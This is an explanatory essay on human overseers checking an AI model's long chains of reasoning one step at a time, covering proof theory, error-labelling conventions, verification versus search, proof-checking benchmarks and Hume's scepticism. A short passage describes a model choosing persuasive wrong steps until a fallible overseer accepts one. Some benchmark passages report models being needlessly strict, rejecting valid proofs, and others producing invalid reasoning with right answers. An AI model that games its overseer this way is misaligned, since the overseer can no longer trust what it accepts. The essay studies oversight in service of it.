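# Checking an AI's reasoning one step at a time: human supervision of long chains of deductions

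## What does it mean to check one inference given the earlier ones?

Stepwise checking is a way for a person to supervise an AI system that reasons at length. The system, usually a large language model (a program trained to produce text), writes out its reasoning as a chain of claims that starts from given premises, with each later claim based on earlier ones. The person, called the overseer, takes the claims in order and checks only whether each new one follows from those already accepted. People who work on AI safety are interested in the method because models now produce arguments whose conclusions nobody can confirm just by looking at them. An overseer who could never have found such an argument may still be able to follow it one step at a time.

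The overseer keeps a list of accepted claims. The list starts with only the premises, which are the facts stated in the problem and the background knowledge everyone takes for granted. When the model proposes a new claim, the overseer asks whether it must be true if the accepted claims are true, a relation logicians call entailment. If so, the overseer adds the claim to the list, and it may support later steps. If not, the overseer rejects it and the model has to propose another. Sometimes the overseer cannot tell because the model has skipped too much reasoning, and should then ask for smaller steps.

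*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) uses a school problem that shows the routine to illustrate the screen on which people graded a model's solutions at OpenAI. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? If the numerator is x, the denominator is 3x − 7, so x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7), which expands to 5x = 6x − 14, so x = 14. The fraction is then 14/35, which equals 2/5. An overseer who found the cross-multiplication too quick could ask the model to split it into smaller steps. Those steps would reveal the unstated premise that 3x − 7 is not zero, which the fraction needs in order to be defined.

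### Why local checks can add up to a proof

The procedure is close to the definition of a mathematical proof that David Hilbert gave in the 1920s. In Hilbert's *On the Infinite* (1925), a proof consists of inferences that each conclude T from a formula S and the formula "S implies T". Each premise must be an axiom or the last formula of an earlier inference, or must result from one of these by substitution. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates this in modern terms. A proof is a sequence of statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which every Aᵢ either is an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". In *The Foundations of Mathematics* (1927), Hilbert called a proof in this form "a concrete and surveyable object", meaning that a reader can go through it from beginning to end by looking only at the signs.

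The chain an overseer checks is less strict than a formal proof. It can use the problem's premises as well as the axioms, and the overseer accepts any step that preserves truth, whatever rule it uses. Nesterov points out that mathematicians are no stricter in their own papers. Full formality is required only when software checks the proof. The basic argument for checking locally still holds, because it assumes only that the premises are true and that no accepted step leads from true claims to a false one.

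If the premises are true and every step preserves truth, then every claim in the chain is true, however long the chain is. The proof is by induction. The first derived claim, claim 1, relies only on premises, so it is true. If claims 1 to n are all true, then claim n + 1 is true as well, because it relies only on premises and some of those n claims. Logic courses use this induction to show that a system of deduction is trustworthy, and Harvey Mudd College's notes apply it to the length of the proof. The result, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* puts it, is that no deduction takes anyone from true premises to a false conclusion.

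If the premises are true but the conclusion is false, the chain must contain a first false claim. Everything that claim relies on is true, so the step that produced it does not preserve truth. The fault is confined to that step and the claims it directly relies on. An overseer who never accepts a bad step will therefore never accept a false conclusion from true premises, even without understanding where the whole argument is going. Real overseers make mistakes, and the induction alone does not solve that problem.

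### Valid, sound and useful steps

Two terms from philosophy, validity and soundness, cover most of what an overseer judges. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Similarly, a single step is valid if its claim follows from the claims it relies on, whether or not those are true. It is sound if it is valid and relies only on true premises and other sound steps. The overseer checks only validity, because if the accepted claims are all true premises or sound steps, any valid step that relies on them is also sound.

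A step can be valid without being useful. From 5x = 6x − 14 a model may correctly conclude that 10x = 12x − 28, which gets nobody closer to x. An overseer who checks only entailment would have to accept pages of such steps. Some grading schemes therefore label them separately. Lightman and colleagues gave their graders a "neutral" label that covers, among other things, poor suggestions that are technically valid, and *VersaPRM* (2025), on training models to grade reasoning in many subjects, separates a "good" step from one that is merely "OK" because it is correct but redundant. Conversely, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of how researchers grade such chains, describes models that write invalid reasoning and still give the right answer, having in effect guessed it from the question. This is much worse for supervision than a redundant step,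 which only wastes the overseer's time, because an invalid step voids the guarantee even when the answer is right.

Lee and Hockenmaier add a criterion they call coherence, which helps explain why the overseer needs a third response besides yes and no. If you delete a line from the middle of a correct solution, the next line is still valid, because it can eventually be deduced from what remains. But a reader can't tell where a number in it came from, so the overseer should ask for smaller steps. How small they should be is partly a matter of taste. Two research teams, for example, disagreed over whether an explanation had to include the statement "A part of something is present in that something."

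Some steps report a fact instead of drawing an inference, and that fact need not follow from the earlier steps. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, built a collection of language models' answers to general-knowledge questions around this difference. One sample chain says that Texas has 39.53 million people and California has 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the inference from the two figures is valid. For this reason, and because the two kinds of thinking interfere with each other, the researchers separated checking the logic from checking the facts. Annotators judging the logic took every stated fact as true, and a separate task compared the facts with passages from Wikipedia.

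This distinction matters in practice because 1,979 of the 3,360 steps in the main collection brought in outside knowledge. An overseer who asked only whether a step follows from the earlier ones could not judge those steps. The sensible approach is to look up the outside fact and, if it is correct, add it as a new premise, though the conclusion is then only as reliable as the source.

### A chain that goes wrong

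You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, use a faulty solution to the fraction problem that they adapted from Lee and Hockenmaier. The model begins properly, with x for the numerator and 3x − 7 for the denominator, and then writes three lines:

- x/(3x − 7) = 3/5
- 5x = 9x − 20
- x = 5

The model made a copying error in the first line, writing the fraction as 3/5 when the problem gives 2/5. The error is in a premise, not an inference, so a checker has to compare the line with the problem to catch it.

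The second line is invalid even if we accept the miscopied equation. Cross-multiplying that equation gives 5x = 3(3x − 7), or 5x = 9x − 21, not 9x − 20.

The last line is valid, because if 5x = 9x − 20, then 4x = 20 and x = 5. But the answer is false. It is a propagated error, which means a false claim validly derived from an earlier mistake.

The second mistake helps to hide the first. Correct arithmetic on the miscopied equation would have given x = 21/4, a number awkward enough to send a careful reader back to the start. The slip from 21 to 20 gives a whole number, 5, instead. Substituting 5 into the original fraction gives 5/8, which exposes the error at once. But this checks the answer rather than an inference, and it is possible only because anyone can test the answer to this problem.

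An overseer following the procedure would stop at 3/5. The model would correct that line, and the other two would not appear in their current form. Someone who reads on anyway has to decide what to assume about the earlier lines. Ought's *Checking reasoning steps*, a programming tutorial, has a model judge each step assuming the previous ones are correct, whereas ARES, the method of You and colleagues, uses only claims already found sound. x = 5 passes under the tutorial's approach but fails under ARES, because the only equation left to support it is the one with 2/5, which gives 14.

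### Why labels after the first error need a convention

When one step gets a value wrong, later steps may use that value and still follow every rule of algebra, and people can reasonably disagree over whether to call those later steps correct. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well AI systems find mistakes in mathematical solutions, gives the example of a step that computes x = 2 instead of x = 3. It avoids the dispute by marking only the earliest error in each solution.

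Lightman and colleagues also stopped labelling at the first incorrect step. They wanted a fair comparison between grading steps and grading whole solutions, and labelling later steps would have given step grading an even larger advantage in information. They also wanted to limit the graders' work. When a solution has no easily checked answer, a grader already has to find the first mistake to decide that the solution is wrong, so grading the steps up to that point takes little extra work.

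Others have chosen differently. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked people to find the first major mistake and then labelled that step and everything after it incorrect. Jacovi and colleagues treat the logical correctness of a step as undefined once it follows a logically incorrect one. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, object to throwing away the rest of the chain. They link each step to the particular earlier steps it needs and judge it against those alone, which lets them distinguish a "native error", a fault in the step itself, from an "accumulation error", a good inference from a bad premise. Applied to the faulty fraction chain, the main conventions give these labels:

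| Convention | x/(3x − 7) = 3/5 | 5x = 9x − 20 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues; Zheng and colleagues | error | no label | no label |
| Uesato and colleagues | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | native error | native error | accumulation error |
| You and colleagues | ungrounded | invalid | propagated error |

The best convention depends on what the labels are for. An overseer deciding whether to accept a conclusion can stop at the first error, since the model has to repair that step before anything that depends on it can count. Someone trying to salvage a long argument needs labels on the later steps too, because chains branch, and a mistake in one branch may leave another untouched. *BioPRM* (2026), which applies step labels to laboratory protocols, does not automatically treat unchanged steps as erroneous when they follow an error. Models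 also sometimes correct their own mistakes. *VersaPRM* allows such a correction to count as a good step, but the rule of Uesato and colleagues would label it "incorrect".

The "first error" can mean either the first false claim or the first invalid step. The backwards induction located the first false claim, but the first invalid step can come earlier, at a true claim that nothing on the list supports. *LeanPRM* (2026), which uses proof-checking software to label the steps of ordinary written proofs, marks the first step that lacks justification. ProcessBench counts a missing justification only when it affects the validity of the solution. A checker trained on the stricter rule should therefore flag errors earlier than the ProcessBench annotators did, and at three successive points in one training run, the number of these early flags rose from 158 to 236 to 379. Some may be false alarms,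 but the counts alone don't distinguish those from flags that result from the stricter rule. These differences in labeling also make scores hard to compare across datasets.

### From Descartes to language models

The idea of judging a long argument link by link is at least four centuries old. In the third rule of *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, which he wrote around 1628 and never published, Descartes separates intuition, a grasp so clear that it leaves no room for doubt, from deduction, which moves through a series of such insights. We can't see a long deduction all at once. We know that its last link connects with the first because we remember following the chain and seeing each link join the next, so the certainty of a deduction depends on memory. Descartes warns in the seventh rule that "the least oversight immediately breaks the chain", and in the eighth he tells the reader to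 stop on reaching something that the mind cannot see clearly enough, which is roughly what the overseer does at 3/5.

Descartes had two remedies for weak memory. One was to go through the chain repeatedly until one could take in nearly all of it at once, which is hopeless for a machine-written argument of several thousand claims. The other, in the sixteenth rule, was to write down whatever one has to retain, and the list of accepted claims does this. A larger difference is that Descartes mostly had in mind one person both finding and checking the argument, whereas here an AI finds it and a human checks it. His remark in the third rule that authors who have committed themselves to a mistaken opinion defend it with "the subtlest arguments" is perhaps closer to the overseer's position.

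AI researchers call the idea process-based supervision, which means training or overseeing a model by judging the steps it took to reach an answer. Outcome-based supervision judges only the final answer. Ought, a research organisation, argued in 2022 that process-based supervision would let people use AI for long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research, where no outcome is available to grade, and that it would give systems less room to game the measure of success. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two methods on grade-school mathematics the same year. Lightman and colleagues followed in 2023 with harder problems and process reward models, which learn from human judgements of steps how to score new ones.

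Zheng and colleagues had experts check mathematics solutions with correct final answers. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those to the hardest olympiad-level set, so a right answer was poor evidence of right reasoning on the hard problems. The solutions came from open models of 2024, and the rates for current systems may well be lower. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that research on models' abilities cannot rely on grading outcomes alone, because this does not distinguish a system that reliably builds correct steps from one that exploits shortcuts.

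## Why would checking a step be easier than finding it?

A solver looking for an argument has to choose among many possible next steps, most of which don't lead to the conclusion, while a reader checking the argument only has to follow the steps the solver chose. Suppose a derivation takes 20 steps and the solver could make any of 30 moves at each one. There are 30²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹, possible chains, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. An overseer who receives one finished chain has 20 inferences to check.

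The comparison is somewhat unfair to the solver, because nobody searches that blindly. A solver experienced enough to rule out all but two moves at each step would still have about a million chains to search. If someone could tell the solver after every move whether it was on the right track, 600 tries would be enough, 30 at each of 20 steps. So nearly all the work of searching arises because the solver can't tell which permissible moves will be useful when choosing among them.

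Factoring 8,051 is a small example. Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 could divide it by each prime in turn, and would fail 22 times before reaching 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. A solver could also find the factors in seconds by noticing that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7). The difficulty of a search therefore depends a good deal on who is searching, but multiplying 83 by 97 takes the same effort however the two numbers were found.

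### Whether a step follows and whether it helps

Anyone who knows the rules of chess can tell whether a move is legal, but choosing a good move takes years of practice. Similarly, whether a step in an argument follows depends only on the accepted claims it uses. In the fraction problem, 5x = 6x − 14 follows from 5x = 2(3x − 7) whatever the model writes next. But whether expanding the brackets was a good idea depends on the rest of the search, and often nobody knows until it is over.

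The solver has to find a step and determine whether it follows, but the overseer only has to determine whether it follows. Checking can still take a little searching. By step 20 there are 19 earlier derived claims, and if the new step combines two of them without naming them, the overseer may have to consider 171 pairs. The solver can remove that work by citing the claims it used.

### Certificates and Gödel's question

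Computer scientists study the gap between finding and checking through two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a polynomial in the input's length n, such as n² or n³. NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, 83 is a certificate that 8,051 has a divisor other than 1 and itself, and checking it takes a single division. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, defines a problem as being in NP if there is a checking relation R, computable in polynomial time, and a fixed number k such that the answer for an input w is yes exactly when some certificate y, no longer than |w|ᵏ, satisfies R(w, y).

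The definition doesn't limit how hard it is to find y. Factoring is an example of how much harder finding y can be than checking it. Cook points out that an algorithm can now decide in polynomial time whether a number has such a divisor, but theorists doubt that any ordinary algorithm can find the divisor that quickly. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on their being right.

A formal proof is also a certificate, because a machine can check it symbol by symbol. In *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann* (1956), written fifteen years before Cook's first paper on the subject, the logician Kurt Gödel asked how hard such proofs are to find. Suppose a machine receives a formula F and a number n and decides whether F has a proof n symbols long. Let Ψ(F, n) be the number of steps it needs, and let φ(n) be the largest value of Ψ(F, n) over all formulas F. Gödel wanted to know how fast φ(n) grows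 for the best possible machine. He said one can show φ(n) ≥ kn for some constant k. In their notes to the letter, Peter Clote and Jan Krajíček record that S. R. Buss presented a proof of this bound in 1992.

Gödel wrote that if φ(n) grew only about as fast as kn or kn², machines could take over all of mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions except choosing the axioms. A mathematician would pick an n so large that, if the machine found nothing, "there would be no point in thinking further about the problem". With an alphabet of 50 symbols, trial and error would have to search about 8 × 10¹⁶⁹ strings of length 100. If φ(n) grew like n², the machine would need only some multiple of 10,000 steps. Gödel thought this entirely possible. Most theorists now expect the opposite, though Cook agrees about the consequences. If P equals NP and the algorithm is practical, he writes, a computer could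 find a formal proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length.

Whether P equals NP was still an open question in late November 2026 (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). By then, AI systems had proved a closely related result. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI that computing the permanent, a particular algebraic expression, takes more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. Theorists had treated this problem as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. But in October, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow and William Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity* (2026) reported. The hypothesis had set a minimum time for solving a standard NP problem, so the gap between checking and finding a solution to that problem is smaller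 than many experts had assumed.

P versus NP matters less to an overseer than one might think. Fortnow's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) separates the formal conjecture from the everyday idea that whatever we can check efficiently we can also compute efficiently. The conjecture concerns the hardest cases as inputs grow, and Cook notes that even if P ≠ NP, fast algorithms might still solve most cases that come up. The overseer's position depends on how the effort a person would need to find the argument compares with the effort that person needs to check it, and faster machine search changes neither.

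A recent result in number theory shows how large that difference can be. The Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026), in *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了*, describes an OpenAI model's eight-page proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These are hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of functions that encode how primes are distributed, and mathematicians had tried for decades to rule them out. Ben Green of Oxford shortened the proof to five pages, which an expert can check in a few hours. The number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman said that proofs like this strongly suggest P ≠ NP. That seems too strong, because a machine did find the proof, and people may have just missed a trick, as most of us do with 8,051. Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, made roughly this point when he said that what counts as obvious depends on the mathematician.

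### The case for relying on the gap

Jan Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk from his time leading alignment work at OpenAI, treats it as a general principle that checking something is easier than producing it, and says this holds in many domains. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can tell which smartphone they prefer without being able to build one. Bugs in a large program are hard to find, but a programmer can easily confirm one when shown the line and an input that makes the program fail. Leike grants some exceptions, mostly from cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. He claims that the principle holds for academic research, including AI alignment research, which he hopes to hand over to AI.

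Checking a bug report is much more like checking a single reasoning step than judging a match or a phone is. A spectator reads the scoreboard and a shopper tries the phone, so both judge an outcome, but a single inference has no such outcome to judge. A bug report, like a good step, is a specific claim that comes with the material needed to check it.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that checking is easier than solving for some tasks but not all. Sudoku puzzles take a long time to solve and moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and recommending a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

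Breaking these tasks into steps helps the overseer with only some of them. A Sudoku solver can justify each entry by pointing to the numbers that rule out every alternative, so the overseer can check each entry separately. The 900-digit sum also breaks into easy steps, one per column, but an overseer who checks all 900 columns has redone the sum. Checking saves no work here because addition involves no search that the overseer could skip. Claims about the diet do not follow from anything on the overseer's list, so somebody would have to run the trial to check them.

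Wei's most optimistic example is a website like Instagram. A team takes years to write one, but a layperson can quickly see that it works. I trust this example least as a guide to supervision.

A layperson who clicks around a website will notice visible faults, such as a broken button, but not hidden ones, such as passwords stored in plain text.

Wei also observes that preparation can make checking even easier relative to finding a solution. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to grade, and good test cases let a programmer check code without reading it. An overseer can similarly settle the definitions and standard theorems before the chain of deductions begins. Wei proposes a "verifier's law", under which the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and lists five properties that matter: agreement on what a good solution is, checks that take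 seconds, the ability to run many checks at once, low noise, and a way to rank solutions by quality. Human judgements of hard mathematical steps meet the first criterion reasonably well, but they are slow and difficult to make in large numbers.

### Wentworth's objections

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the intuition that checking is easier than finding comes from a biased sample. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so even a proof that P ≠ NP would show only that some of these problems are hard to solve. Outside NP, checking can be harder than finding. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop.

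The example is correct, but its checker has to judge a program that comes with no argument about whether it halts. An overseer can reject a program that doesn't obviously halt and ask for a reason to believe it does. One easily checked reason would be that a counter falls by one on every pass through the only loop, which ends when the counter reaches zero. Every program that halts has a certificate, the record of its run, though that record can be arbitrarily long. A program that runs forever may have no certificate showing that it does.

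Wentworth worries more about claims that cover every possible case, particularly when somebody is trying to fool the checker. Anyone can confirm a security hole once an attacker demonstrates it, but confirming that a program has no holes requires ruling out every attack. Complexity theory has a version of this problem. A tautology is a formula that is true whatever the truth values of its variables. Cook explains that if a widely held conjecture is right, no proof system has short proofs of all tautologies. Some true claims may therefore have no chain of deductions short enough for anyone to check.

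A step in an argument is valid if its premises can never be true while its conclusion is false, so calling a step valid is a claim about every possible case. People can check that claim without going through every case when the step applies a rule they already know is valid. For example, someone who knows the distributive law can confirm that 2(3x − 7) equals 6x − 14 without testing every value of x. An overseer therefore needs to know the relevant rules to check a step by looking at that step alone.

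Wentworth's argument about outsourcing research begins with a comic sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The client can't make a coherent request or recognise a bad answer, and more rounds of feedback won't help, because the client never notices the failure. Wentworth expects people who hand alignment research to an AI to be in much the same position. The usual reply is that companies constantly buy work their managers could not do themselves.

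Stepwise checking partly answers Wentworth's argument. Two lines in a plane that are both perpendicular to a third are parallel, so any chain that concluded there could be seven mutually perpendicular lines in a plane would contain a bad step, and an overseer who knows school geometry could find it. But the argument still applies to the start and end of the chain. If the overseer states the wrong problem or misreads the conclusion, the result can be useless even when every step is valid.

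Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) traces much of a wider disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to this question. Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano believes checking is generally easy, not just easier than finding. Checking can be easier than finding and still be hard. Aaronson's *Podcast about the Topic* (2026) describes how the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009, spent several weeks doing almost nothing but trying to understand OpenAI's proof of it. Subhash Khot, who posed the conjecture, and other specialists worked through it with her. Several weeks is far less than 17 years, but few overseers have that much time or such expert help.

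### Where the advantage shrinks

Checking quickly loses its advantage over finding as steps get larger. Suppose the model presents the 20-step derivation as five larger steps, each combining four of the original ones. To fill in one larger step, the overseer has to find three missing claims, and with 30 options for each, there are 27,000 sequences to consider. If the model went from the premises to the conclusion in a single step, the overseer would have to do almost the whole search. This is why the overseer's right to ask for smaller steps matters so much.

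An overseer can use that right only after noticing that something is missing. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from a model's attempt to prove that the circle is the shortest smooth closed curve enclosing a given area. The model showed that a shortest curve must have constant curvature and so must be a circle, and it concluded in step 9 that the circle is the shortest. The conclusion is true, but the expert who checked the proof marked this step as a fatal error because the model had never shown that a shortest curve exists.

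Whether a reader catches an error in a step can depend on whether they have seen that kind of error before, as an old false proof shows. Let N be the largest positive whole number. If N were greater than 1, N² would be larger still, which is impossible, so N = 1. The only mistake is the assumption that there is a largest number. A reader who has seen this mistake before will look for it when checking a step in a longer proof, and one who hasn't will probably accept the step.

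An overseer may also lack the knowledge to check a step that is written out. When a model cites a theorem, the overseer has to know the theorem's conditions and whether they hold. Kong and colleagues found, for instance, a proof that included a claim of a strong form of convergence for a series but didn't establish the conditions for it. The overseer can ask the model to derive the theorem from more familiar facts, but this may add as many steps as a textbook chapter.

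A model that selects steps for persuasiveness is harder to supervise, because its search can find wrong steps that the overseer will accept. If an overseer accepts 5% of wrong steps and the judgements are independent, a model that tries 100 different wrong steps has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 99.4%, of getting at least one accepted. The basic procedure allows this, since the model may propose another step after every rejection. An overseer could limit the number of attempts or treat a run of rejections as a warning.

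### Do models that prove well also check well?

In July 2026, Kong and colleagues tested models on both writing and checking proofs. In one half of their benchmark, models had to prove 245 results, 200 at undergraduate level and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. In the other half, they had to judge whether each of 888 proofs written by models was valid. Experts with doctoral-level training had already checked these proofs and separated fatal errors from slips that an author could easily repair. A model earned full credit only if both its verdict and its reasons matched the experts'.

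The best prover, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 64.5% on the undergraduate problems and 48.9% on the doctoral ones. The best checker, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 65.1 on a measure that balances performance on valid and invalid proofs. Random guessing gets about half the verdicts right but will never prove a theorem, so these scores don't show that checking is as hard as proving.

Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 3.6% of the valid proofs but accepted 62.1% of the invalid ones, while GPT-5.5 rejected 21.1% of the valid proofs and accepted 26.7% of the invalid ones. These figures count only the verdicts. When scoring also required correct reasons, the models' scores on invalid proofs fell by 12.3 points on average, because they had rejected some of those proofs for the wrong reason.

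For a closer comparison, the researchers took 31 doctoral-level problems that appear in both halves, with 91 proofs to check. These are the results for six of the 11 models, with reasons counted:

| Model | Proving | Checking valid proofs | Checking invalid proofs | Balanced checking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 62.1 | 53.3 | 63.7 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8 | 96.5 | 47.2 | 63.3 |
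| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7 | 68.5 | 63.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 99.5 | 41.4 | 58.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.7 | 95.9 | 32.5 | 48.5 |

Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between proving and the balanced checking score was only 0.214, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. GLM-5.2 had the highest balanced checking score but was a middling prover. Better provers tended to do better on invalid proofs (0.784) but worse on valid ones (−0.492). The strongest provers seem to have been too strict. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in the full set, 94 of them through excessive strictness, such as objecting to a conventional omission.

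The bottom row is the best evidence in the table for a gap between finding and checking. gpt-oss-120b could prove almost none of these theorems, yet it accepted nearly all the valid proofs and earned about a third of the available credit on the invalid ones. But it missed most of the errors, which is a poor basis for supervision. The correlations are not very precise, since they come from only 31 problems and 11 models. The proving scores also come from an automatic grader, which accepted 79.4% of valid proofs and rejected 85.0% of invalid ones in a separate test.

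GPT-5.5 was also bad at noticing kinds of mistakes that it rarely made. Only 2 of its 94 failed proofs had structural errors, such as an incomplete argument or a wrong reference to an earlier step. When checking proofs, it accepted 25 invalid ones with structural errors and another 74 with faulty reasoning. Kong and colleagues suggest that catching these errors requires examining the whole argument rather than making local checks. That may be true of a model that reads a proof in one go, as the models did here. An overseer who had to list the accepted claims behind step 9 would have a chance to notice that the existence of a shortest curve is not among them.

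## If every step is accepted, how likely is the conclusion to be right?

The guarantee behind local checking holds only if the overseer never accepts a bad step, and no overseer is that reliable. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that the rules of mathematics are certain but the people who apply them make mistakes. He concluded that our trust in a result should depend on our past record and on how hard the question is, and so "all knowledge degenerates into probability".

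Hume observed that merchants with long accounts did not rely on the accountant's skill alone, but set the accounts out in a way that gave extra security. A long sum is only a series of additions of two numbers, and if each addition were certain, the total would be too. Hume took the total to be uncertain, so he concluded that even a single addition is only very probable. This reverses the induction behind local checking, because he reasoned from a doubtful conclusion to doubtful steps.

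He then extended the argument to our estimate of our own reliability. That estimate is also a judgement that may be wrong, so we ought to doubt it, then doubt our assessment of that doubt, and so on forever. Hume thought each new doubt must weaken the original belief until nothing was left of it. He didn't expect anyone to stop believing things. He took the argument as evidence that belief depends more on feeling and custom than on reason.

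### Replies to Hume

Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, quotes Thomas Reid's early objection that a second judgement in favour of the first should strengthen it. Hume himself had noticed that a mathematician grows more confident with each reading of a proof, and even more so when friends approve it.

Millican explains the disagreement by distinguishing two kinds of repeated uncertainty. An accumulator bet pays out only if several predictions all come true, so each extra prediction lowers the chance of winning. But each extra witness who reports the same event usually makes it more likely that the event happened, even if that witness is only slightly more likely than not to tell the truth. A chain of deductions involves both kinds, since each new step is like an extra prediction and each new check of an old step is like an extra witness. Hume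 was right that confidence should fall as the chain gets longer, but wrong to assume that checking must lower confidence too.

Millican's main objection is that nothing obliges us to continue the regress. Suppose you get 95% of quadratic equations right, and a mistake in the next one will cost you $1,000. Insurance against a mistake is then worth $50. If records show that your estimates of your own accuracy run three points too high, the insurance is worth $80, but your solution to the equation is still the best one you have. You will almost certainly have no records for checking that three-point correction in turn. Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012), in *Skepticism about Reasoning*, add that an estimate of reliability can be too low as well as too high. Further doubts may therefore lower the original belief, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on facts about the case that can't be settled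 by logic.

There is also a mistake in the usual arithmetic, which Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, point out. Let A be the claim that the first thousand whole numbers add up to 500,500, and B the claim that A is probably true. Earlier philosophers who put Hume's regress into numbers multiplied the probability of B by the probability of A given B, and continued in the same way for every further doubt, so the result shrank towards zero. But A can be true even if B is false, and the correct formula is a sum:

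P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)

In their example, each claim has a probability of 0.9 if the next one in the regress is true and 0.5 if it is false. As the doubts accumulate, the probability of A falls from 0.9 to 0.86 to 0.844 and approaches 5/6, with each doubt lowering it by less than the one before.

This helps less with a deductive chain than it might seem to. If a claim's only support is the step before it, the second term is close to zero and the probability is again roughly a product. In a chain of 300 such claims, each with a 99% chance of being right if the previous one is, there is about a 5% chance that all of them are right. The sum helps when the overseer has some other reason to believe the conclusion, such as a numerical test.

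### Why a list of credible claims can contain a false one

In *The Paradox of the Preface*, David Makinson (1965) described an author who believes every statement in a new book. Readers have found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes that at least one statement in this one is false. Each of these beliefs is reasonable, but they can't all be true.

Probability helps explain this. If a book contains 300 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, we should expect three to be false, and the chance that none are false is again about 5%. Makinson tentatively answered that each belief can be rational even when the whole set isn't. He admitted the unwelcome consequence that the author would have to change some beliefs to hold a rational set. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), Makinson allows that it may be reasonable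 to keep an inconsistent set, and treats joining uncertain conclusions with "and" as a "lossy" rule.

An overseer's list of accepted claims has the same problem. Once a claim with a 99% chance of being true is on the list, the overseer treats it as certain, so the three-hundredth claim looks as secure as the first. For short chains, the overseer can limit the chance of an error without assuming the claims are independent, because the chance that at least one claim is false is at most the sum of each claim's chance of being false. Ten claims at 99% are therefore all true with a probability of at least 90%. For 300 such claims, the chances of being false add up to more than 1, so the limit is useless.

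### Four correct steps and a score of 0.18

Ought's programming tutorial has a small example of this problem. Beth bakes 4 × 2 dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. The solution has four steps: 4 × 2 dozen is 8 dozen, 8 dozen is 96, 96/16 is 6, and so each person gets 6 cookies. A language model gave these steps probabilities of 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83 of being correct. The product of these probabilities is 0.18, although every step is correct.

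The probabilities for each step can be multiplied even if the steps aren't independent. The chance that four steps are all correct equals the chance that step 1 is correct, times the chance that step 2 is correct if step 1 is, and so on. The model judges each step as if the earlier ones were correct, so its answers are the conditional probabilities this rule uses.

But the chance that the answer is right can be higher than 0.18, because a faulty argument can reach a true conclusion. If this had been a yes-or-no question on which bad arguments gave the right answer half the time, the chance of a right answer would have been 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.5, or 0.59. The product is a minimum only if the probabilities match how often such steps are correct, and these almost certainly don't. A probability of 0.57 for 12 × 8 = 96 would be reasonable only if 43% of steps like it were wrong.

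In this four-claim version of the preface paradox, a checker that accepted any step with a probability above one half would have accepted all four steps and recorded no doubt.

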